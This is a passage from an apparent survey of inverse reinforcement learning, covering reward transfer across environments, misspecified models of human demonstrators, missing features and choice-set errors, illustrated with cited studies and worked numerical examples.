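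The experiments tested the method on random environments with 20 states and 5 actions. Each learner had ten training dynamics and 100 expert demonstrations. In the *uniformly diverse* sets, rewards transferred poorly between every pair of dynamics, while in the *arbitrarily diverse* sets some pairs were much more alike than others. The table gives the worst suboptimality over 1,000 unseen dynamics, multiplied by 100 and averaged over 20 runs.

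| Method | Uniformly diverse training set | Arbitrarily diverse training set |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice from the start | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Warm-up, then active choice | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| IRL, taking each set of dynamics in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| An earlier active method | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Copying, one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| IRL, one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |

The reward learned in a single environment did worse than plain copying in both columns. This contradicts Ng and Russell's original argument for learning rewards, at least when the reward can take any value for each state and action. A copied policy repeats old behaviour, which is often tolerable in a new environment, but a false reward can lead the robot to optimise for the wrong goal. That probably matters more when the score is the worst result out of 1,000.

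Most of the improvement in the uniformly diverse case comes from using several environments. Taking turns reduces the loss from 18.18 to 3.15, and active choice reduces it only slightly further, to 2.86. Active choice matters more in the arbitrarily diverse case, where taking turns barely beats copying. The version without a warm-up did best in both cases, although the theorem doesn't cover it. Villin and colleagues conclude that their warm-up is longer than necessary.

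In a second experiment, the learner could choose from 100 random mazes, each with three goals of different value. Active choice without a warm-up did as well with 20 demonstrations as taking turns did with 100. It often chose mazes that had no solution. Demonstrations in these mazes can still be informative, because a noisy expert who is walled off from every goal wanders evenly, which shows that the ordinary squares are all worth the same.

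These environments are small enough for exact calculation, and the method must find the best policy for every set of dynamics it uses. Villin and colleagues leave larger problems, including neural-network rewards, to future work.

### Predicting one particular change

Often an engineer only needs a reward that gives the right answer after a specific change. Economists have studied which changes allow this. In Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021), *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, a prediction is *identified* if every payoff function that fits the data gives the same prediction. A prediction can be identified even when the data don't determine the payoffs.

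In the household example, suppose someone offers the owner an extra 1 for driving onto the rug. The short route is then worth 7.6 under both the true and the rival reward, so they give the same prediction. They also do so if the tiled route is closed, because they assign the same value to what is left. But if a new carpet cleaner halves the spill penalty, the short route is worth 7.8 under the true reward, which predicts that the owner will favour it. The rival has no spill penalty, so the short route is still worth 6.6 under it, and it predicts that the owner will favour the tiles.

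Kalouptsidi and colleagues prove that this pattern holds in general. Predictions are identified when known amounts are added to payoffs or an option is removed, but usually not when payoffs change by a percentage or the transition probabilities change. Assuming a formula for the payoffs can make many predictions about new transitions identified, including most of the examples in the economic literature, provided that the formula is correct.

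Kalouptsidi and colleagues' study of American farmland shows how much a convenient assumption can matter. An earlier model of when landowners plant crops had set some of the costs of switching land use to zero, because the data couldn't determine them. They used land resale prices to estimate these costs and rejected the assumption. The old and new models made the same prediction about a lasting change in crop returns, because that prediction is identified. The models made different predictions about a rise in the cost of replanting, similar to a fertiliser tax, and some were in opposite directions.

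When the data don't determine a single prediction, a researcher can report a range. The follow-up paper *Counterfactual Analysis for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, by Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues, calculates bounds on outcomes such as average welfare. These bounds get tighter as the researcher adds assumptions.

*Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) proposes that a robot choose whatever performs best under the least favourable reward that fits the data. In the house with the mat, suppose the only candidates are the true reward and the rival. The tiles are worth 7.29 under both, while the mat is worth 8.6 under the true reward and 6.6 under the rival. A robot that maximises its worst-case value takes the tiles and so loses 1.31 under the true reward. A robot that minimises its worst-case *loss* takes the mat,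 since it can lose at most 0.69 there and 1.31 on the tiles. The robust approach limits the harm from not knowing the reward, but the designer still has to choose between criteria that can lead to different actions.

Knowing the new environment in advance can also reduce statistical error. Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study a learner with demonstrations from one environment and records of transitions, without rewards, from another. Estimating the reward first and then planning with it in the new environment passes any error left in the first step's equations straight into the plan. Hao and colleagues instead solve the equations for both environments together, so that small errors of this kind cancel to first order, though other sampling errors remain. Their guarantee for the joint method also requires the data from the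 first environment to cover the states and actions that the best policy in the new environment would use. Tests in a simulator of sepsis treatment supported this comparison of the joint and two-step methods.

However, as in economics, both approaches use a convention to choose among the rewards that fit the demonstrations. If the true reward doesn't satisfy the convention, the joint method can give a more accurate estimate of the wrong reward.

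*ConTraIRL* (Gui, Doshi and Banerjee, 2026) considers a robot that has seen demonstrations with a particular goal and others with particular dynamics, but never the two together. For example, it might have watched fast running on a normal floor and slow running on a slippery one, and now has to run fast on the slippery floor. The method trains one neural network to represent the dynamics and another to represent the goal, then sums a reward from each. It assumes that the learner receives labels for the dynamics, the goal and the stage of the task.

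On four simulated control tasks, the method earned between 93% and 97% of the expert's return on new combinations. A version with one network for both factors earned 27% on the ant task. But these results also used expert data from the new combination, amounting to 20% of the states in one expert run. On Half-Cheetah, the return fell from 95% to 53% with half as much of this data, to 27% with a quarter, and to 4% with none. Gui and colleagues say that transfer without this data is outside the scope of their work. The method therefore reduces the demonstration needed in the new setting but still requires some.

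### How this fits with the impossibility theorems

These results are consistent with Skalse and Abate's impossibility theorems because each positive result assumes a smaller class of rewards, uses more environments or gives a weaker guarantee.

| Result | Reward class | Environments with demonstrations | Where transfer works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skalse and Abate | Any function of state, action and next state | One | No guarantee after any change in dynamics |
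| Fu and colleagues | State only | One, with linked states and certain outcomes | All dynamics |
| Rolland and colleagues | State and action | Two that pass the rank test, with policies known exactly | All dynamics |
| Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, two experts | State and action, bounded | Two with a large enough angle | All dynamics, with some loss |
| Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, one expert | State and action, bounded | One | Similar dynamics, with some loss |
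| Villin and colleagues | Linear in known features of state and action, bounded | Several, chosen by the learner | All dynamics, with a bias for anything not covered |
| Hao and colleagues | State and action, fixed by a convention | One | One known target, if the convention is true |
| Gui and colleagues | State only, given labels for dynamics, goal and stage | Several, plus some expert states from the target | New combinations of familiar goals and dynamics |
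| Kalouptsidi and colleagues | State and action | One | Some changes to payoffs and options, but generally not to dynamics |

The results for two environments assume that the reward depends only on the state and action, and they can fail if it also depends on where the action leads. On the slippery grid, suppose the true reward for moving right is 1 wherever the robot lands. The first floor sends the robot straight, up-right or down-right with equal probability, and the second does so with probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. A reward of 1 for landing straight ahead, −9 for up-right and 11 for down-right averages 1 on both floors, so the demonstrations can't rule it out. On a third floor, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the same reward averages −2 and the robot stops going right. To rule out this reward, the learner would have to watch the expert on a floor where the two diagonals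 have different probabilities.

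## What happens when the demonstrator does not behave as assumed?

A learner with the wrong behavioural model treats a person's mistakes as preferences. Nearly all the transfer guarantees in the previous section assume a correct model of how the demonstrator's choices depend on the reward, so they do not apply here.

For example, a student might keep putting off an essay. Each evening the student can watch television, which is worth 0, or write, which has an immediate reward of −2 for the effort and leads to an essay worth 10 two steps later. With a discount factor of 0.9, writing is worth 0.81 × 10 − 2 = 6.1. But the short-sighted student acts with a discount factor of 0.4, so writing seems worth 0.16 × 10 − 2 = −0.4. Under the Boltzmann rule with β = 1, the student writes on 40% of evenings.

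A learner that assumes a discount factor of 0.9 must fit the same 40%. It solves 0.81G − 2 = −0.4 for the essay's value G and gets about 2, a fifth of the true value. An assistant that plans with this reward would treat writing as a small loss and encourage television, which leaves the student 6.1 worse off each evening. Observing more evenings would only increase the learner's confidence in the wrong estimate.

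A learner that looks for the wrong bias can do just as badly. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, describe a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and finishes late. The student underestimated the time needed, but a learner that assumes a bias toward short-term rewards might conclude that the student enjoys long nights of writing, and delete the draft so that the student can enjoy writing it again.

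### Which errors are harmless?

Skalse and Abate worked out exactly which errors the three standard behavioural models are robust to. Their strict test requires that, for any true reward and with unlimited data, the learned reward ranks all policies in the original environment in the same order as the true reward. A weaker version requires only that the two rewards have the same optimal policies.

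| Assumed model | Errors that leave the whole ranking correct | Errors that leave the best policies correct |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann | A wrong noise level, and nothing else | Any, if the demonstrator takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often |
| Maximum causal entropy | A wrong entropy weight, and nothing else | Some, but with no simple description |
| Optimality | None | None |

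The first column follows from the three changes to a reward that preserve its ranking of policies. Potential shaping and next-state redistribution don't affect what a Boltzmann demonstrator does, so they can't explain behaviour that departs from the model. Scaling affects behaviour in the same way as changing β, so a learner that assumes half the true β infers rewards twice as large, which leaves the ranking unchanged. Any other departure from the model leads the learner towards a reward that ranks some policies wrongly.

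The optimality model has no such tolerance for wrong assumptions about the demonstrator. It predicts the same behaviour for all rewards that share the same best policies, so a learner that assumes optimality cannot misread any other pattern of behaviour and still infer a reward with the right best policies.

The noise level can depend on the reward in any way, so a person may be more careful when more is at stake overall. But for a given reward, the noise level has to be the same in every state. A driver who chooses carefully by day and carelessly at night passes only the weaker test.

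Even the two noisy models, maximum-entropy and Boltzmann, are not interchangeable. Suppose a left turn leads to one route worth 1, and a right turn leads to three routes worth 0.5 each. With an entropy weight of 1 and no discounting, a maximum-entropy driver values the right turn at 0.5 + log 3, or about 1.6, and takes it on 65% of trips. A learner that assumes the Boltzmann rule would wrongly conclude that turning right is better.

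The short-sighted student fails both tests by choosing the worse option most of the time. If the essay were worth 15, the student would write on 60% of evenings, and the learner would at least find the right action. But the guarantee has to hold for every reward. Skalse and Abate (2024) proved that a wrong discount factor breaks this guarantee in nearly every environment, however small the mistake. On their 0-to-1 scale for differences in ranking, the learned reward's error cannot be guaranteed to stay below 0.5.

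Skalse and Abate also proved that, for any continuous behavioural model, an arbitrarily small change in the observed policy can produce an error close to 1. But the proof relies on rewards close to zero, such as those of a driver who barely cares which of two roads to take. If that driver takes road A on 50.1% of trips, the learner infers that A is better, and at 49.9% it infers the reverse. They think such rewards are unlikely in practice and suggest excluding them.

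### When does a better model give a better reward?

In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) asked whether the error in the inferred reward shrinks as the model of the person improves. They measured the model's error by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities match and grows as they differ more.

Their first result is that small departures from the assumed model can cause large errors in the learned reward. For any environment with continuous actions, any dataset and any assumed model, there is a demonstrator whose behaviour is as close as you like to the model, in every state and for every reward, but whose data lead to a reward with a squared error of more than half the largest possible value. This holds even when the recorded actions are the demonstrator's most likely ones.

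The proof adds narrow spikes of probability at exactly the actions in the dataset. If the record contains a steering angle of 3.217 degrees, the invented driver is much more likely to choose 3.217 degrees than 3.218. Spikes that narrow hardly change the divergence, but they can completely change which reward fits best. Hong and colleagues point out that real drivers do not behave this way.

Their second result excludes such spikes. It assumes that as a reward parameter rises, an action that has become less likely never becomes more likely again. For example, someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla won't switch to vanilla because chocolate gets better. A stricter form of this condition, called *strong log-concavity*, gives

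expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average divergence,

where c measures how strongly the condition holds and the average is over the states the demonstrator visits. Halving the model's error then halves the bound. The condition is not automatic, and Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem that violates it.

In the example of the student's essay, the learner's estimate also improves gradually as its assumed discount factor approaches the true one, 0.4. A learner that assumes 0.9 values the essay at 2, one that assumes 0.5 values it at 6.4, and one that assumes 0.4 values it at 10.

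This does not contradict Skalse and Abate's theorem about discount factors, because Hong and colleagues also assume that the data determine a single reward, which rules out the potential shaping the theorem depends on. That assumption is reasonable when only one number is unknown, as with the essay, but much less so when the reward has a separate unknown value for every transition.

The bound can also be too loose to use. For short-sighted demonstrators, Hong and colleagues use the gap between the true and assumed discount factors to derive a limit on the divergence. With two actions, rewards between −1 and 1, and discount factors of 0.8 and 0.9, the limit is 20. Even a model that predicts a 99:1 split when the person chooses evenly has a divergence of only 1.6.

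Their experiments are more encouraging than the formula. In three grid environments, the unknown quantity was the reward for reaching a distant goal. The agent could settle for a nearer waypoint worth 1, and 30% of moves went in an unintended direction. Some simulated demonstrators were short-sighted and favoured the waypoint, like the student with the television. Others underestimated how often moves went wrong. In both cases, small divergences led to small errors in the inferred reward. The same held in Lunar Lander, a game of landing a spacecraft, where the unknown quantity was the position of the landing pad and the demonstrators misjudged the engines or had not finished learning to play.

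Hong and colleagues also collected games from ten people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a policy to imitate the pooled games and treated it as the true human. The error in the inferred position fell as they moved the learner's model of the human from near-optimal play towards this policy. This is decent evidence that better models help, but the learner had to infer only one number, and its best model was the same policy that stood in for the human.

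### Can irrational people reveal more?

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that a perfectly rational demonstrator is often not the easiest to learn from. They simulated eight kinds of departure from rational planning, including random noise, optimism, short-sightedness and a heavier weight on losses, in 20 randomly generated environments with ten states and two actions. The learner had 64 candidate rewards, saw up to 30 steps at a time, and knew exactly how the demonstrator was irrational.

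For every kind of bias except the altered weighting of gains and losses, at least one strength of the bias made the reward easier to infer than rational behaviour did, and optimism helped most. Biased behaviour can reveal more because a rational person often does the same thing under many different rewards. An optimal driver always takes road A, whether it is better than road B by 1 or by 3. A Boltzmann driver with β = 1 takes it on 73% of trips if it is better by 1 and on 95% if it is better by 3.

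The effect also appeared in a driving simulator with four possible rewards. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two cars under all four rewards. Drivers who planned only three or five steps ahead merged in most cases, but left the road to overtake when the reward gave enough weight to speed.

| Steps the driver plans ahead | Information gained about the reward (maximum 1.386) | Similarity of learned and true reward (maximum 1) |
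|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.696 | 0.999 |
| 5 | 0.562 | 0.940 |
| 7 | 0.004 | 0.350 |

By both measures, which come from different learning methods, the most far-sighted driver revealed the least about the reward. Chan and colleagues suggest training people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task to a robot.

All of this requires the learner to model the bias correctly. A learner that assumed Boltzmann noise when the demonstrator had some other bias did far worse, sometimes worse than if it had ignored the demonstrations and kept its prior. With 64 equally likely rewards, the prior gives the true one a probability of 1.6%. A learner that treats a bias as a preference can assign high probability to a false reward and leave the true one with much less than 1.6%. Which bias the demonstrator had mattered little compared with whether the learner modelled it correctly.

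But an approximate model of the demonstrator's bias often helped. In many cases, a learner that assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength did better than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality. The learner also did better when it confused two forms of short-sightedness, a low discount factor and a fixed planning horizon.

### Can data separate what people want from how they fail?

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that no amount of behaviour can separate a person's bias from their reward. This would mean that a learner can't avoid the harm of assuming the wrong bias by learning the bias and the reward together. They describe a person as a reward R plus a *planner* p, a rule that turns any reward into a policy. The learner sees only the resulting policy, p(R).

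For any policy and any reward, there is a planner (a map from rewards to policies) that produces that policy from that reward. One such planner ignores the reward and always produces the observed policy. So every reward remains possible. Whatever a robot then does, its loss under some reward is at least half the largest loss that any policy could suffer under any reward.

This is a worse problem than the ambiguity in earlier sections, because watching the person in more environments may not help. An owner who dislikes spills and plans well will take the tiles past the rug in one house and the short route over the mat in the other. An owner who loves spills but always picks the worst way to cause them will do the same in every house.

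Scientists usually reject such explanations because they seem contrived, so Armstrong and Mindermann ask whether a preference for simplicity would rule them out. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Three absurd explanations turn out to be about as short as any explanation can be:

- The person wants nothing, and the planner always produces the observed policy.
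- The person gets a reward of 1 for each observed action, and the planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The person gets a reward of −1 for each observed action, and the planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward.

Any explanation must contain enough information to reproduce the policy, and these contain little else. The explanation that the owner loves spills is also about as simple as the explanation that the owner hates them, since the two programs differ only in a couple of signs.

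Armstrong and Mindermann prove that, given a reasonable programming language, the three absurd explanations are nearly as short as possible and reversing the reward adds almost no length to an explanation. They only conjecture that the sensible explanation is much longer, pointing out how much detail a full account of human bias would need and how often people disagree about what counts as rational. Even if the conjecture is false, the result about reversal is enough to show that simplicity alone cannot identify the right reward.

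People nevertheless often agree when they judge each other's aims and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that don't come from observation. They call these *normative assumptions* and hope that a few would be enough.

Shah and colleagues tested that hope. They assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. This doesn't rule out the reversed reward, so they also assumed either that the learner knows the true reward for some tasks or that the person is close to optimal. They then trained a neural network to act as the planner and used it to infer the reward from the person's behaviour.

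There were six kinds of simulated demonstrator, including optimal, short-sighted and overconfident ones, each with and without Boltzmann noise. Each learner received 8,000 demonstrated policies in random 14 × 14 grids. The table shows the true reward earned by planning with the learned reward, as a share of the best possible, averaged over all twelve demonstrators.

| How the learner models the demonstrator | Share of best possible reward |
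|---|---|
| Assumes an optimal planner | 67.0% |
| Assumes a Boltzmann planner | 79.7% |
| Learns the planner, with true rewards for 7,000 of the tasks | 89.5% |
| Learns the planner, starting from an optimal one | 86.4% |
| Learns the planner, with neither kind of help | 2.6% |

A modest assumption does break the tie, at least here. The learner in the last row made no such assumption. It was the best at predicting an optimal demonstrator's moves in new grids with the walls rearranged (72.4%, against 63.6% for the learner that started from an optimal planner), yet its reward was nearly worthless, scoring the same 2.6% for every demonstrator. That constant score suggests that everything the network learned went into the planner and nothing into the reward. Accurate predictions in a new environment are therefore poor evidence that a learner has found what someone wants.

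Using a neural network as the planner also reduced the reward obtained. When the demonstrator was optimal, an exact planner that assumed optimality recovered 98.1% of the best reward, while the network trained with known rewards recovered 86.9%. The exact planner fell to 8.7% when the demonstrator had Boltzmann noise. Shah and colleagues concluded that, for now, learners need some middle ground between assuming a bias and learning it from scratch.

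Assuming that people are nearly optimal also introduces a bias. It rules out the owner who loves spills, because such an owner would have to be extremely incompetent. But the student's behaviour fits both a patient person with an essay worth 2 and a short-sighted person with an essay worth 10. The assumption wrongly favours the patient person, who is closer to optimal. It works best for people who make few mistakes.

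### Can several imperfect demonstrators make up for one another?

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) replaces the behavioural model with a declared limit, ε, on each demonstrator's suboptimality. The method keeps only the rewards under which every demonstrator loses at most their own ε compared with the best policy. To fix the scale, it requires the rewards to be non-negative and sum to 1.

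Suppose there are three routes, A, B and C. One driver splits trips evenly between A and B, another splits them evenly between A and C, and each driver's average reward per trip is within 0.1 of the best route's. Rewards of 0.4 for A, 0.6 for B and 0 for C are consistent with the first driver's choices, which would average 0.5 when the best route earns 0.6. The second driver would average only 0.2, so adding that driver's choices rules out these rewards, even though neither driver is necessarily optimal.

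Kim and colleagues prove that each new demonstrator can only shrink the set of possible rewards. They also give two conditions under which the truly optimal policy is nearly optimal for every remaining reward. The first is that some mixture of the demonstrators behaves almost optimally. The second is that the demonstrators together expose every badly wrong reward and the declared limits are nearly exact, even if no demonstrator is near-optimal. By contrast, they construct cases where maximum-entropy and ranking methods keep a fixed error even as the demonstrators approach optimal behaviour as a group. Methods that fit probabilities tend to give high rewards to whatever people do often, including common mistakes.

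The approach rules out the reversed reward, since the demonstrators would be terrible at pursuing it. It leaves the older ambiguity, because a constant reward still passes every test. Kim and colleagues add further rules to choose among the remaining rewards, and report better results than the baselines in a grid environment and in fine-tuning a language model.

The result depends on the declared limits. The student writes on 40% of evenings, losing about 3.7 per evening on average. If a teacher declares a limit of 3.7, the essay could be worth anything from 0 to about 10, a range that includes the true value but doesn't narrow it down much. If the teacher thinks the student loses at most 1, the method caps the essay's value at about 4.5, which excludes the true value. The method therefore needs someone to know how badly the student is doing before it can infer what the student wants.

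### What can a demonstrator who is still learning reveal?

A beginner's choices depend on beliefs that may be wrong and will soon change. In *Learning from a Bandit Learner*, Petriconi, Menet and Vernade (2026) study this in a simple setting, where a gambler is working out which of several slot machines pays best. The observer sees which machines the gambler plays but never the payouts.

Instead of the machines' true payouts, they try to recover the gambler's current *beliefs* about the differences between them. They assume that the gambler picks machine a with probability

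qₐ = v((μₐ − κ)/σₐ),

where μₐ is the payout the gambler expects, σₐ is the gambler's uncertainty about it, v is a known increasing function, and κ makes the probabilities sum to 1. The uncertainty depends on how often the gambler has played each machine, which the observer can count. So the observer can run the formula backwards. If v is the standard normal curve, the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2, and the uncertainties are 0.5 and 1, the gambler believes that the first machine pays about 1.26 more.

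This works only while the gambler is still exploring. An error of 0.001 in the probabilities changes that estimate by about 0.005. If the probabilities were 0.998 and 0.002, the same error would change it by about 0.3. A gambler who learns quickly soon settles on one machine, so the observer has few rounds that provide reliable information.

Recovering the true payouts is harder still. The number of times an efficient gambler plays a bad machine grows only with the logarithm of the total number of rounds. Petriconi and colleagues cite a 2022 result showing that the error in the estimated payouts can then shrink no faster than one over the square root of that logarithm. Halving this limit from its value at 1,000 rounds would take roughly a trillion rounds.

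The observer must also know the gambler's initial uncertainty and how much the payouts vary, and be able to estimate the gambler's probabilities in each round. Petriconi and colleagues allow the gambler to depart somewhat from the formula, but this increases the error. Slot machines have no changing states, so the method doesn't yet apply to someone learning to drive or to steer a robot.

### Does a bias found in one domain hold in another?

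Knowing the reward in one task lets a learner measure a person's bias there and correct for it in other tasks. Suppose the student also puts off a tax form, and the learner knows the refund is worth 10. If the effort and delay are the same as for the essay, filling in the form on 40% of evenings implies a discount factor of 0.4. The learner can then use that factor to work out what the essay is worth.

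This requires the same bias in both tasks, and there are reasons to doubt it. Armstrong and Mindermann discuss experiments on *anchoring*, in which an irrelevant number, the last digits of their social security number, changed how much people would pay for goods. The effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Shah and colleagues call their assumption of a constant bias "very strong" and expect people to use different rules of thumb in different kinds of tasks.

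None of these experiments tests the question on people. Shah and colleagues gave each simulated demonstrator one fixed bias, and the ten people in Hong and colleagues' study played a single game. Assuming the right kind of bias often helps even when the assumed strength is wrong, which gives some hope for closely related tasks, but this finding also comes from simulations.

Suppose the student now writes on 51% of evenings. If the student's discount factor for essays is 0.45, the essay is worth 10. A learner that uses the 0.4 from the tax form infers 12.7, which is much closer than the 2.5 it would infer by assuming 0.9. But if the student puts off only taxes and has a discount factor of 0.9 for essays, 2.5 is correct, and using 0.4 makes the essay look about five times as valuable as it is.

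## What happens when the reward's features or the model of the environment are wrong?

A learner with a perfect model of how the demonstrator plans can still infer the wrong reward, because it also relies on a list of features, a list of the demonstrator's options and a model of the environment's dynamics. If any of these is wrong, the learner explains the behaviour by giving weight to the wrong features.

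### When the feature that matters is missing

If an engineer leaves "coffee spilled" off the household robot's list of features, the learner can fit the owner's detour by assigning a penalty of 2.4 to touching the rug. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) examines whether a robot can detect that its list is missing a feature it needs.

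Most learners fix the Boltzmann rule's β in advance, but one method estimates it together with the reward weights, while keeping the weights' overall size fixed. If some set of weights explains a movement well, the estimated β is high. If the movement looks almost random under every set of weights, the estimate is low for all of them, and the robot can ask for help or ignore the movement.

Twelve people guided a robot arm that carried a cup of coffee from a cupboard to a table, past a laptop. The robot's reward could use three features: efficiency, distance from the table and distance from the laptop. When the researchers asked people to keep the cup away from the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave a high β and the right weights. When they asked people to keep the cup away from their own bodies, a distance the reward had no feature for, β was low for every set of weights.

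The check failed when the person started from a different position. Some paths that avoided the person's body now also avoided the laptop, and from one of them the robot inferred with high confidence that the person cared about the laptop. A robot using that reward would stop avoiding the person's body as soon as someone moved the laptop. Other people passed close to the laptop while avoiding their own bodies, and their demonstrations gave a low β, so varied demonstrations can expose the mistake. Bobu and colleagues warn that longer lists of features make such mistakes more likely, because they offer more ways to explain any one movement.

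In another study, 12 participants pushed the arm to correct it as it moved. The robot compared each push with the gentlest push that would have changed its known features by the same amount. If the person pushed much harder than necessary, they were probably trying to change something those features didn't capture, so the robot barely updated its reward. This worked significantly better than learning from every push when the robot lacked the relevant feature, and about equally well when it had the feature.

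Participants noticed fewer unwanted changes with the cautious method, but they didn't rate the robot significantly better at understanding them or completing the task. A robot that ignores a push it can't explain avoids learning something false, but it still carries the cup at the wrong angle.

### High accuracy from the wrong feature

An engineer worried about missing features might give a neural network every available measurement and let it learn which ones are relevant. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) tested this on three simulated robot tasks. The researchers produced good and bad attempts at each task and used the true reward to label the better attempt in each pair. They trained a network to learn a reward from 52,326 of these comparisons, then trained a policy on that reward.

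| Task | New comparisons predicted correctly | Success rate with learned reward | Success rate with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The learned reward gave the bad policies higher scores than the good ones, so policy training did not cause the failure. In the feeding task, nearly all the attempts approached the mouth from the front, so the learned reward relied on the *signed* difference between the positions of the spoon and the mouth instead of the distance. If the spoon moves from 5 cm in front of the mouth, to the mouth, to 10 cm behind it, a reward of minus the distance gives −5, 0 and −10, while a reward of minus the signed difference gives −5, 0 and +10. The robot therefore moved the spoon towards the back of the person's head.

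In the reaching task, fast-moving joints were slightly more common in the good attempts, and the robot learned to fold its arm and spin. Removing irrelevant measurements such as joint speed helped a lot in that task, but not in feeding, where the network had misused a relevant measurement, the position of the spoon.

Hiding a relevant measurement did even more damage. In one version of the feeding task, the learned reward led to success 97.3% of the time, but only 4.0% when information about the food was hidden. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99.0% of the time without that information. The robot could therefore feed the person without it, but the learner needed it to infer a good reward.

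Tien and colleagues also tried penalising the robot for straying from the situations in the training data, but this made performance worse. A hand-made feature that recorded whether the robot had scratched the itch helped most with scratching. This supports Ravichandar and colleagues' concern about structure, since an engineer would have to invent a new feature like this for each task.

A similar confusion can occur even when the reward is correct. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) gives the example of CoinRun, a video game in which the coin is always on the right. Agents trained on it can learn to run right instead of fetching the coin.

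### When wrong features cost little

In *Reward-Estimated Hypergradient for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Black-Box Follower*, Kusaka, Kudo and colleagues (2026) got much better results with wrong features. In their simulation, one agent (the leader) sets the insulation and airflow in an eight-zone building. Another agent (the follower) then runs the heating and cooling according to its own reward, which the leader can't see. The leader uses IRL to estimate that reward and predict how the follower will respond to changes in the building.

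| Features used by the leader | Leader's average score |
|---|---|
| Correct | −129.6 |
| No terms for interactions between zones, though the true reward has them | −128.4 to −129.5 |
| Three weights fixed at 1, 1 and 1 instead of 8, 3 and 8 | −129.9 |
| Two irrelevant features added | −131.8 |
| Five irrelevant features added | −130.9 |
| None: the leader ignores how the follower will respond | −153.2 |

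The three wrong weights did little harm because they belonged to the features that the follower's behaviour gave the least information about. The method already discards estimates based on so little evidence. But the score only measures how well the leader does in this building, so it doesn't show whether the reward would work in another. A weight of 1 instead of 8 could matter a lot in a building where that zone affects what the follower does.

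### Options the person never considered

Not using an option is evidence of dislike only if the person knew about it. In the earlier example of the driver, never taking road C was good evidence for the weights (1, 2.614) over (0.5, 0.614). Suppose the second pair is correct, but the driver has never heard of road C. A learner that starts with both pairs equally likely and assumes the driver knows all three roads will favour the wrong pair by about 30 to 1 after 20 trips.

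*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging because they haven't noticed the cheaper one. A robot that assumes the shopper compared both packets infers that the shopper likes flashy packaging and high prices.

They tested such errors in four grid environments with patches of lava. A simulated person picked the best path from one list of options, and the robot interpreted the choice using a different list. The table shows the average loss compared with a robot that had the correct list, so a negative number means the error helped.

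| Robot's list compared with the person's | Best path on either list | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves out some of the person's options | On both lists | 0.04 |
| Adds options | On both lists | −0.04 |
| Leaves out some options and adds others | On both lists | −0.001 |
| Adds options | Only on the robot's list | 0.228 |
| Leaves out some options and adds others | Only on the robot's list | 2.059 |

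The errors in the first two rows cancel exactly on average, though an individual error can still be harmful. Freedman and colleagues prove that errors cancel this way whenever the person would choose the same path from either list and each mix-up is as likely as its reverse, because swapping the two lists turns every loss into an equal gain.

The last row includes one loss of 24.7. Suppose a person has only two bad paths to choose from and takes the one that crosses slightly less lava. If the robot's list of possible paths leaves out the worse one and includes several better ones, the person seems to have chosen the worst path available, so the robot infers that the person likes lava.

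Freedman and colleagues suggest that engineers should assume a long list of options, because the worst errors can occur when the list leaves out options the person considered. But a long list can also lead to errors. In one of their tests, a simulated person considered only paths that ended at the goal, although a path that avoided the lava and never reached the goal was better. The robot assumed the person had considered that path too, so it made a mistaken inference and lost 0.666 in reward. All the tests were small simulations, mostly with randomly chosen lists, so they don't show how often real people overlook options.

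### Information missing from the record

The demonstrator may also have seen something that is missing from the learner's data. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) describes doctors who give treatment A to patients with low blood pressure, a quarter of the total, and treatment B to everyone else. If the data don't include blood pressure, the patients look identical and the doctors seem to choose B 75% of the time. A learner that assumes the Boltzmann rule with β = 1 then infers that B's reward is higher than A's by log 3, or about 1.1, for every patient. A system that optimises this reward would give B to all of them, including the quarter who need A.

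Benac and colleagues estimate how much information would have to be missing for the doctors' decisions to make sense, without trying to reconstruct it. They first fit one reward to all the patients and freeze it. They then add the smallest adjustments to the reward for each patient that bring the doctors' decisions close enough to optimal. Large adjustments suggest that something important is missing from the record. They report that the adjustments grew with the amount of missing information and changed little when the missing information was unimportant.

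A standard learner assumes the record is complete and treats the surprising quarter of decisions as errors. This method instead assumes the doctors decided correctly and explains those decisions by missing data. If the doctors are making mistakes, it will wrongly indicate that the record is incomplete.

### Learning with the wrong dynamics

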